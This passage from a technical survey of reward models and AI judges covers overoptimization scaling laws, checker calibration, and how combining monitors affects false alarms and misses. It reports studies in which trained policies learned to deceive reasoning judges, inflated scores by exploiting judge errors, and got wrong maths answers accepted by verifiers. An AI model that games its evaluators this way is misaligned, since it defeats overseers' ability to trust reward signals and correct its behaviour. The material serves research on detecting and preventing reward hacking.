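$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies give every answer the same probability, and it grows as $\pi$ concentrates on answers that $\pi_0$ seldom gave. When the reward model picks the best of $N$ answers, it equals $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is about 5.9 for $N = 1{,}000$ and 10.0 for $N = 60{,}000$.

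Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-$N$ selection, the gain in the gold judge's score over the starting policy closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d).$$

The coefficient $a$ sets how fast the answers improve at first, and $b$ sets how fast the reward model's errors cancel the improvement. The gain peaks at $d = a/(2b)$, where it equals $a^2/(4b)$.

If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, the gain peaks at 2.5 when $d = 5$ and returns to zero at $d = 10$. If a better reward model halves $b$ to 0.05, the gain peaks at 5 when $d = 10$, the point where the first model's gain is gone. These numbers are only an illustration, since reaching $d = 5$ by best-of-$N$ would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, and the experiments stopped at about $d = 3.2$. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up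 to $N = 60{,}000$.

A slightly different curve fit reinforcement learning best, $R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same gain, so $d$ is not comparable between the two methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

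Larger reward models were more robust. In best-of-$N$ selection, both coefficients changed roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the reward model's size, so each doubling in size lowered $b$ by about the same amount. In reinforcement learning, the same $a$ fitted every size and only $b$ fell.

Gao and colleagues also suggest that random noise in the reward model's scores lowers $a$. If the noise is independent of true quality and has the same variance, only half of any rise in the scores reflects a rise in true quality. But in this simple model noise can't make true quality fall, so it can't explain why the gold score eventually drops. Gao and colleagues attribute that drop, and therefore most of $b$, to answers outside the reward model's training data.

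This explanation gives a reason to retrain the reward model as the policy changes. If developers do so in $k$ rounds, each round covers only a distance of $d/k$, and the total gain from reinforcement learning is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b \log d + b \log k).$$

Retraining adds $b\,d \log k$ if $a$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round, which Gao and colleagues assumed but did not test.

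More training data also helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the gain that $M$ comparisons can support:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\mathrm{KL},\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of answer quality and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, so even a perfect reward model can only learn which of those is best. The best of $n$ random draws from a normal distribution lies at most about $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ standard deviations above the average. With $p = 1$, the data limit is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000. Once the KL divergence passes $\log(1 + 2pM)$, further optimization can't raise the limit, but it can still exploit the reward model's errors. In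 experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the best gold score did grow roughly with the square root of $\log M$.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Gao and colleagues warned that their law might break down once policies could actively manipulate the reward model, which policies in 2022 could not do. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by researchers at Meta and Yale, describes a possible early case.

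The gold judge in this study was gpt-oss-120b, a general reasoning model. The judges that supplied the rewards were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, trained to predict the score from 0 to 9 that gpt-oss-120b would give an answer. Some predicted the score immediately. Others reasoned first, which they learned by imitating gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and then through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to gpt-oss-120b's. The researchers then trained three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on general requests for up to 1,200 steps.

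The policies exploited the judges that did not reason, whatever their size. Most policies eventually earned the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose for a time and then fell sharply. With larger judges, the fall generally came later and from a higher peak, which fits the earlier law. But neither using a judge with 14 billion parameters nor penalizing KL divergence prevented the fall.

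Policies trained against the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to deceive the judges, which the researchers discovered by reading the outputs. The judges had at first seemed to solve the problem, because the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed quickly. An 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge used deception consistently in the 100 outputs the researchers inspected. Warning gpt-oss-120b about the trick in its instructions did not help.

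The small Llama policy was trained against a 4-billion-parameter judge, but it could deceive two far more capable ones. The second, GPT-4.1, played no part in the training and is a standard judge for Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark of chat models. On Arena-Hard's creative writing questions, the policy beat the baseline model about 90% of the time and ranked above several frontier models of 2025.

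The judges' accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict how training would turn out. The table shows how closely six of them agreed with gpt-oss-120b before any policy trained against them, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement on ordinary answers | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | Exploitation: low by the end |
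| 8B, reasoning: imitation, then reinforcement learning | 89.3 | High by the end |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Exploitation: low by the end |
| 8B, reasoning: reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Exploitation: low by the end |
| 4B, reasoning: imitation, then reinforcement learning | 85.9 | High by the end |
| 4B, reasoning: reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Exploitation: low by the end |

The judge in the table that agreed most with gpt-oss-120b, by a small margin, used grading criteria that gpt-oss-120b had written for each request. The policies still exploited it. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than a point in their agreement with gpt-oss-120b, but training against them had opposite outcomes.

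Gold scores were also highest for policies trained against judges that wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning before scoring, lower with judges that wrote about 200, and lowest with judges that wrote about 40. The smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, reduced the decline in its policies' gold scores but did not prevent it.

### Judges of creative writing

Raychev and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. Their gold judge was the 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes, which gives a verdict without reasoning. At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, judges that reasoned agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that only answered. Yet in seven of eight settings, the gold judge preferred the story-writing models trained with judges that only answered.

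The table shows how many Elo points the policy with the answer-only judge was ahead by when each policy was at its best. In Elo, the rating system used in chess, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead with answer-only judge (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
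| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. Five of the eight intervals exclude zero. None of the intervals account for differences between training runs, because the results come from one run per judge in each setting. Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more of their gains later in training, falling an average of 130 points from their peak, compared with 60 for the others.

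Larger judges helped even when they were bigger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, replacing a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the peak Elo score from 1,488 to 1,719. But among reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one (1,507 against 1,451). In a formula fitted to all 16 runs, each doubling of an answer-only judge's size is associated with about 136 more Elo points, and each doubling of the policy's size with about 176.

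Training a judge for longer could make it more accurate but less useful for training a policy. One reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge 79.2% of the time after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version produced the better policy.

Raychev and colleagues offer a short calculation to explain how this is possible. For a pair of the policy's own stories, let $\Delta$ measure how much more the policy now favors the truly better one than the starting policy did. If the judge chooses correctly, the loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\beta$ is a constant. If it chooses wrongly, the loss is $-\log \sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. The difference is

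$$-\log \sigma(-\beta\Delta) + \log \sigma(\beta\Delta) = \beta\Delta,$$

so a wrong choice changes the policy's update by $\beta$ times the gradient of $\Delta$, which is different for every pair of stories. Two judges that are each wrong 20% of the time can therefore push a policy in different directions. Unrelated errors partly cancel out, while errors that all favor the same kind of story add up. Accuracy counts the errors but does not reveal which kind they are.

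### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

The two studies taught judges to reason in different ways. The creative writing study used only reinforcement learning, which rewarded the judge for the right verdict regardless of its reasoning. When the Meta and Yale researchers also used only reinforcement learning, policies exploited the reasoning judges much as they had exploited judges that did not reason. Policies achieved lasting high scores only with judges that had first learned from the gold judge's reasoning. The two studies' results are compatible for reinforcement learning alone, the method both tried.

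*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines what a judge can learn when only its verdict is scored. In the paper's example, someone is upset after a presentation went badly. One reply is kind and practical, and the other is cold and clinical. The judge correctly picks the kind reply, but gives its bulleted list as the reason. The verdict counts as correct on a benchmark, but a policy trained against this judge could learn to write lists instead of showing sympathy.

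Lai and colleagues measured how often judges reach correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. They had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each correct verdict and check whether the judge's reasons matched it. They compared RRM-32B, a specialized generative reward model, with Qwen3-14B, a general model less than half its size. The two were almost equally accurate (74.7% and 74.1%) on HelpSteer3, a benchmark of human preferences, but 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had the wrong reasons, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. Lai and colleagues then used each model to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's results on other tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

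Training Qwen3-14B with rewards for the verdict alone raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 to 75.5%, but it also raised the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons to 46.9%. When Lai and colleagues gave a reward only if both the verdict and the reasons were right, accuracy reached 76.3% and that share fell to 29.2%. Judges trained this way also produced better policies. In an 8-billion-parameter judge, verdict-only rewards changed the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons very little. Gemini 3 Pro decided which reasons counted as right, so a judge with sound but different reasons could lose credit.

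This helps explain why reasoning judges can be accurate but still work poorly for training other models, though not why judges without reasoning did well in creative writing and badly in the Meta and Yale study.

### When the gold judge is wrong too

Both studies treat the scores of a learned model, the gold judge, as the truth, and in both the most successful judges were those most like it. In the Meta and Yale study, the gold judge reasons before it answers, and the successful judges had copied its reasoning. In the creative writing study, the gold judge answers without reasoning, as the successful judges did, and it belongs to the same Qwen3 family and was trained by the same method. Judges that resemble the gold judge probably share many of its errors. When a policy exploits a shared error, both scores rise, and the exploitation looks like progress.

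In the Meta and Yale study, the deceptive outputs leave little doubt that this happened. The evidence is weaker for creative writing. Raychev and colleagues found that when the policy and the answer-only judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories the gold judge rated highest began with the same line. They also had a different model, with 235 billion parameters, compare the best stories from the two kinds of training. It chose those from answer-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, nearly an even split. No human readers compared the stories. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage of answer-only judges may partly reflect their similarity to the gold judge.

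The riddle about the sponge has a similar flaw. From 30,000 attempts, the small reward model picked a remark about potholes, and the gold judge scored it 0.55, higher than it scored the sponge answer.

A gold judge is still useful. If its scores fall while the rewards rise, as GPT-4o's did in Huang and colleagues' training runs, the policy is probably exploiting the checker. Rising gold scores are less informative, because the policy may have improved or may have found an error that the checker and the gold judge share.

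### Training runs with known answers

Maths problems with known answers avoid this weakness. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on grade-school maths and measured their progress against the correct answers. The judges were general models, not specially trained to judge, that received the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The reward was based on how strongly they favored "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the solution was right.

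The table shows results for a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% of the test problems at the start. The false positive rates use a threshold at which each judge accepted 80% of correct answers before training. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | False positive rate at the start | False positive rate after 100 to 150 steps | Policy's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
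| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 45 | 99 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 27 | 86 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 16 | 47 | 33 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 45 | 91 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 28 | 76 | 30 |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 43 | 99 | 2 |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 27 | 89 | 21 |

None of the judges made the policy clearly better at maths. Rewards based on the correct answers did not clearly raise its accuracy either, so the policy may have been too small to learn much in so few steps. A larger policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained about 5 points from rewards based on the correct answers, but no judge clearly improved it.

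The policies could get these rewards with ordinary-looking outputs. In one accepted solution, every step is correct until the last, which adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41. Wang had calibrated the judge's scores on answers from before this training, but the judge still gave this solution 0.82, so its confidence had become misleading.

Within each family, the larger judge was more robust, which is consistent with Gao and colleagues' findings. Size predicted robustness poorly across families, since judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with false positive rates from 47% to 89%.

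A judge's accuracy before training was a better guide to later exploitation in Wang's study than in the others. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, the better a judge could tell the policy's right answers from its wrong ones at the start, the less the policy fooled it later (a rank correlation of −0.69). Wang measured accuracy on the policy's own answers, and all the judges were untrained general models with the same instructions. Accuracy is a less reliable guide when comparing judges with different training. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier more often than the original model, even though its static accuracy was higher (97.9% compared with 93.3%).

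*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily lead to stronger policies. Malik and colleagues conclude that benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training. A developer can use benchmark accuracy to rule out weak checkers, but to choose among the rest, the developer needs to do a trial training run and have the results scored against known answers or by people.

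## Whose confidence can be trusted?

A checker is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives an 80% chance of being correct are correct. A checker's mistake does less harm if the checker is unsure, because a person or a stronger judge can then review the answer. The judge that gave 0.82 to a solution with a wrong sum at the end provided no such warning.

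### Measuring calibration

Suppose a checker estimates the chance that each of ten answers is correct, with these invented results:

| Stated chance of being correct | Answers | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers with similar stated chances into bins and averages the gap between the stated and actual figures:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|,$$

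where $n_b$ of the $n$ answers fall in bin $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of them that are correct and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average stated chance. Here it is $0.5 \times |0.8 - 0.9| + 0.5 \times |0.4 - 0.6| = 0.15$.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the stated chance $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

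$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2 = \frac{4(0.1)^2 + 1(0.9)^2 + 2(0.4)^2 + 3(0.6)^2}{10} = 0.225.$$

Lower is better for both measures, but they can rank checkers differently. A checker that gave all ten answers a 60% chance would have an ECE of zero, since six of the ten are correct, but its scores would not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns of this case. The constant checker's Brier score is 0.24, slightly worse than the original checker's 0.225. If the original checker had stated 80% and 40%, its ECE would also be zero and its Brier score would be 0.20.

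*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Brier score as its main measure because a model gets its best expected score only by reporting its actual confidence. A third measure, AUROC, depends only on ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and the checker in the table gets 0.71.

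### Thresholds and false alarms

Choosing the best of several answers to one prompt requires only a ranking. Squaring every probability, for example, would ruin the calibration but leave the ranking unchanged. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a paper on process reward models, makes the general point that scores can rank answers well without being calibrated.

An overseer usually needs more than a ranking. A rule that releases any answer with at least a 95% chance of being safe works as intended only if answers scored at 95% are safe about 95% of the time. An overseer with time to inspect 50 conversations out of 10,000 has to compare scores across prompts. Low confidence can also signal when to ask for help, provided that it appears on the cases the checker gets wrong.

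Even a good checker can produce mostly false alarms if bad outputs are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are bad, and a checker catches 90% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. It flags 90 bad outputs and 495 good ones, so only 90 of its 585 alarms are correct, or about 15%.

The same calculation in odds makes it easier to see what matters:

$$\frac{P(\text{bad} \mid \text{alarm})}{P(\text{good} \mid \text{alarm})} = \frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{good})} \times \frac{P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{bad})}{P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{good})} = \frac{1}{99} \times \frac{0.90}{0.05} = \frac{2}{11}.$$

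Catching every bad output would raise the share of alarms that are correct to only 17%. Cutting the share of good outputs wrongly flagged from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 65%.

On a benchmark where half the outputs are bad, 95% of the original checker's alarms would be correct. A developer who calibrated the checker there would assign each alarm a 95% probability of being correct. That probability would be far too high in use, even though the checker would still be just as good at telling good outputs from bad ones.

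### General judges are often overconfident

In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 14 general models on 350 JudgeBench pairs. They measured confidence in several ways. In one, the judge stated its confidence from 0 to 100 along with its choice. In another, it judged the pair ten times, and its confidence was the share of votes for the winning answer. The table shows seven of the judges, with accuracy and Brier scores from the stated-confidence method.

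| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, ten votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 0.16 | 0.118 | 0.130 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 0.13 | 0.121 | 0.072 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 0.24 | 0.180 | 0.345 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 0.29 | 0.264 | 0.349 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.7% | 0.35 | 0.327 | 0.423 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.9% | 0.52 | 0.570 | 0.674 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 0.71 | 0.742 | 0.689 |

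Within the GPT-4.1 family, the larger models are better calibrated mainly because they are right more often. If a judge is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its expected calibration error (ECE). On that assumption, average confidence was about 90% for GPT-4.1, 88% for mini and 84% for nano. These averages differ by only about six percentage points, while accuracy ranged from 63% to 27%.

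Tian and colleagues don't explain why six of the 14 judges scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Strict scoring may be part of the reason. They report 42.0% for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, not far from the 46.9% that Qian and colleagues found when they counted a pair as correct only if the judge chose correctly in both orders. Whatever lowered the accuracies also raised the calibration errors, so the largest errors in the table may be exaggerated.

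Ten votes cost ten times as much as one judgment and made calibration worse for most of the judges in the table, though not for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length. A judge that makes the same mistake every time casts ten matching votes, so it looks certain even though it is wrong.

ConfidenceBench tested newer models, but on answering questions rather than judging. Its 200 private multiple-choice questions include some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a much lower ECE than the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.086 compared with 0.344), while GPT-5's was only slightly lower than GPT-5 Nano's (0.067 compared with 0.083). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had a minute per question and internet access.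 Flash-Lite was the worst of the 15 models despite being one of the newest.

Frontier judges still make confident mistakes. Li and colleagues compared GPT-6 with the much cheaper Jev. On preference pairs, GPT-6 had a confidence of at least 0.9 in 25% to 41% of its errors, and Jev in 12% to 21% of its own. This doesn't prove that Jev is better calibrated, because a judge that rarely reports high confidence will rarely be wrong with high confidence. But Jev's confidence was informative. On the 3,744 items where Jev reported a confidence of at least 0.9, it was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 was right 94.4% of the time.

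### Turning reward scores into probabilities

A single score from a scalar reward model trained on preference pairs is not a probability that the answer is correct, because the model's Bradley–Terry loss fixes only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore recommends adding a calibration layer for uses such as safety screening.

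Passing the raw score through the sigmoid function $\sigma$ produces a number between 0 and 1, but that number can be a very poor estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) applied the sigmoid to scores from the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 on answers from four language models. The resulting scores predicted a 90% chance of being correct where the true rate was 47%, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.455.

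The usual repair, Platt scaling, uses labeled answers to fit two numbers, $a$ and $b$, that convert a score $s$ into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(a\,s + b).$$

A score of 2.2 gives $\sigma(2.2) = 0.90$ without the correction and $\sigma(-0.1) = 0.475$ with the illustrative values $a = 0.5$ and $b = -1.2$. The fit can therefore lower an inflated score to a realistic level.

With 100 labels, Platt scaling lowered the Skywork model's ECE from 0.455 to 0.073, but the calibrated scores were still only modestly more useful than a constant. Their Brier score was 0.217, while always answering 47% would score $0.47 \times 0.53 = 0.249$. Using 1,600 labels improved the Brier score only to 0.210. Platt scaling never changes the order of the scores as long as $a$ is positive, so it can't help a reward model separate correct answers from wrong ones. It also uses the same $a$ and $b$ for every prompt,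 so it can't remove the arbitrary zero point that Bradley–Terry training leaves for each prompt.

Calibration is easier when the task is to choose between answers to one prompt, because the zero points cancel. *WildReward* (2026) fits $a$ and $b$ to the difference between two scores and reports that its reward model is well calibrated on such pairs. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) converts reward models' scores for the four answers in each RewardBench 2 item into probabilities that each answer is the best. The better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This link was strongest in the safety and focus domains and weakest in maths and precise instruction following. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small slip can make a maths answer entirely wrong, so a score that tracks general quality is a weaker guide to correctness there.

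### Reading confidence from a judge's hidden states

A judge's internal state can indicate its reliability better than the confidence it states. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained linear probes to estimate reliability from that state. The judge reasons, expresses its uncertainty in words and gives a verdict. The probe then takes the list of numbers that represents the last token in one of the model's layers and uses a weighted sum of them to estimate the probability that the verdict is right. Training picks the weights that minimize the Brier score on verdicts known to be right or wrong, and leaves the judge unchanged. Probes on the middle layers worked best.

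Radharapu and colleagues compared general models with J1 judges, which are models trained specifically to judge. Because the two groups matched in size and family, the study is one of the few controlled tests of how specialization affects confidence. The researchers trained the probes on a separate dataset called PPE and tested them on two benchmarks not used in training. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

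| | JudgeBench, stated | JudgeBench, probe | RewardBench, stated | RewardBench, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B (general) | 0.188 | 0.119 | 0.038 | 0.145 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.263 | 0.135 | 0.007 | 0.190 |
| Qwen 32B (general) | 0.107 | 0.059 | 0.027 | 0.106 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.113 | 0.048 | 0.043 | 0.128 |
| Llama 70B (general) | 0.145 | 0.077 | 0.045 | 0.067 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 0.155 | 0.074 | 0.078 | 0.140 |

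On JudgeBench, training models to judge made little difference to how trustworthy their stated confidence was at 32 and 70 billion parameters, and made it less trustworthy at 8 billion. On PPE's questions with objectively correct answers, J1 helped the 70-billion-parameter Llama (0.074 against 0.131) but not the 8-billion-parameter one. Size helped more consistently, since both 70-billion-parameter Llama judges were better calibrated on JudgeBench than their 8-billion-parameter counterparts.

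The probes improved every judge's calibration on JudgeBench, cutting ECE by 37% to 58%, but worsened it for all six judges on RewardBench. RewardBench is easier, so a judge that is almost always confident is also almost always right, and its overconfidence doesn't show. The 8-billion-parameter J1 judge had a nearly perfect ECE of 0.007 on RewardBench and the worst stated ECE in the table, 0.263, on JudgeBench.

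A well-calibrated probe can also still fail to spot individual mistakes. For the general 8-billion-parameter Llama judge on JudgeBench, the probe's AUROC was 0.52, barely better than guessing, so it mainly lowered the judge's confidence. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the AUROC was 0.71, and low confidence did indicate likely errors.

A probe uses about a tenth as much computation as judging each pair ten times. It requires labeled verdicts and access to the judge's hidden states, which customers of a hosted frontier model do not normally have. If the judge is retrained, the probe may need retraining too.

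### Calibration while a policy trains

Most calibration studies use fixed answers, but a policy's answers change during training. Agnihotri and Kapoor measured calibration throughout a training run. They tested a checker built by their employer, FuturixAI, which is a decision model based on the general model Qwen3.8-27B. The checker takes a maths problem and a solution, without a reference answer, and a trained readout gives the probability that the final answer is correct.

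The comparison judge was the original Qwen3.8-27B, used as an ordinary judge, with its confidence taken from its next-token probabilities. Both checkers received the same prompt and judged every answer with the options in both orders. Their scores were calibrated by Platt scaling on the same 1,024 labeled answers from other models, and the calibration stayed fixed while a 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained for 100 steps.

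Across 25,600 of the policy's answers in each run, the decision model's ECE was 0.074 and the ordinary judge's was 0.141. On average, both underestimated the policy's accuracy. The decision model's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for the whole run, with no sign that the policy had learned to exploit the decision model.

Better calibration did not clearly produce a better policy. Accuracy on a standard set of 500 maths problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the decision model and to 75.5% with the ordinary judge, but the 1.3-point gap between them is within the margin of error. Rewards from the answer key gave 76.9%, and random rewards gave 72.8%. Agnihotri and Kapoor point out that in 57% of the groups of eight answers, all eight were right or all eight were wrong, so the policy could learn little from either checker's rewards for those groups.

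The decision model also scored 77.2 at finding the first error on ProcessBench, compared with 72.2 for a 7-billion-parameter process reward model and 68.2 for the ordinary 27-billion-parameter judge. The ordinary judge's lower score suggests that size alone did not produce the decision model's lead. However, the decision model is almost four times as large as the process reward model, whose 72-billion-parameter version scores 78.3 in its developers' own test.

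The results against a scalar reward model were more mixed. After calibration on 100 labels, the decision model had better Brier scores than the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model on PPE (0.184 against 0.217) and JudgeBench (0.297 against 0.352). The Skywork model did better on RM-Bench (0.079 against 0.160) and RewardBench 2 (0.153 against 0.214), which test preferences between answers, the task it was trained for.

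The decision model became overconfident when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy only on 1,758 problems that it mostly failed. The average reward probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The lower share of correct answers helps explain this. It was 36% in the calibration data, and if nothing else changed, an answer with a stated probability of 50% would be correct only about 27% of the time on the hard problems. The policy still improved to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when it was trained with the answer key, but one run isn't enough to establish that difference.

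The experiment used one small policy, one run per reward and only maths. The checker was about 15 times as large as the policy, so the results are weak evidence about whether calibration would hold if the policy were the more capable model.

### Does calibration carry over to a new domain?

Agnihotri and Kapoor applied the calibration fitted on maths to four other kinds of question without new labels. This lowered the decision model's ECE in all four and raised the ordinary judge's. The decision model remained overconfident about code. When it gave a program more than a 90% chance of being correct, the program was correct 74% of the time, perhaps because reading code without running it can miss a rare failure. Fitting the calibration on 100 labeled programs lowered the ECE for code from 0.142 to 0.090.

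Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested transfer on a larger scale, with 13 general judges and eight domains, including maths, code and summarization. Each judge stated the probability that an answer was correct. Afrin and Shihab fitted a correction in one domain and applied it in another, for 1,176 transfers in all. Besides Platt scaling, they tried temperature scaling, which fits a single number $T$:

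$$p_{\text{new}} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

A $T$ above 1 pulls every probability toward 50%. The table covers the 448 main transfers, which use eight open judges with 1 to 7 billion parameters. A transfer counts as harmful if the corrected probabilities had a worse Brier score than the judge's original ones.

| Correction | Labels from the new domain | Average change in Brier score | Harmful transfers |
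|---|---|---|---|
| Platt, from one other domain | 0 | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature, from one other domain | 0 | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature, from all other domains | 0 | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt, from the new domain | 16 | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature, from the new domain | 16 | −0.171 | 9% |

Platt scaling probably transfers badly to a new domain because its second parameter, $b$, shifts all probabilities to fit the share of correct answers in the old one. Temperature scaling avoids this problem because it has no such parameter.

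These improvements started from very poor probabilities, with an average Brier score of 0.414. The best correction lowered the score to about 0.243, only slightly better than the 0.25 a judge would get by saying 50% every time. Recalibration mostly stopped these small judges from being confidently wrong, but it didn't make their confidence very informative.

Platt scaling fitted on another domain did more harm to judges that started with better probabilities. It was harmful in 55% of transfers for four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised the average Brier score, where lower is better, by 0.052 from 0.232. Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new domain instead lowered the score by 0.052 and did no harm in any of the 56 transfers. These results cover only one frontier judge, and each domain had just 40 questions, so the individual results are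 noisy.

The difference in the share of correct answers between two domains isn't enough to predict a bad transfer. Afrin and Shihab found only a weak correlation between this difference and the harm from Platt scaling (0.25, with an interval that includes zero), and the correlation fell to 0.09 when another model wrote the answers. In their example, a judge gives half the answers a 25% chance of being correct and the other half a 75% chance. These figures are exactly right in one domain and reversed in another. Half the answers are correct in both domains, but the calibration error is zero in the first and 0.5 in the second.

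Better probabilities can lead to worse decisions if the threshold doesn't change. When Afrin and Shihab accepted answers with a probability of at least 50%, Platt scaling fitted on the other domains cut the share accepted from 74% to 37% and raised the expected loss from the decisions. An overseer who recalibrates a checker therefore has to retest the threshold on labeled cases from the domain where the checker will be used.

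## Do different checkers catch different mistakes, and does combining them help?

A second checker can catch mistakes that another misses, but only if the two miss different things. Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of bad outputs. If their misses are independent, only 1% of bad outputs get past both. If they miss the same outputs, 10% get past both, and the second checker adds nothing. Let $m$ be the miss rate of each checker and $\rho$ the correlation between their misses. The share of bad outputs that both miss is

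$$m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m).$$

With $m = 0.1$, a correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7% and a correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%.

The rule for combining the verdicts matters too. The table extends the earlier example of 10,000 outputs, 100 of them bad, and a checker that catches 90% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. It adds a second checker with the same rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first's.

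| | Bad outputs flagged | Good outputs flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Two checkers, either one flags | 99 | 965 | 9% |
| Two checkers, both flag | 81 | 25 | 77% |

Acting when either of two checkers flags an output catches nine more bad outputs than using one checker alone, but nearly doubles the false alarms. Acting only when both flag it removes 95% of the false alarms but lets nine more bad outputs through. Both rules help less when the checkers tend to make the same mistakes.

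### Do models make the same mistakes?

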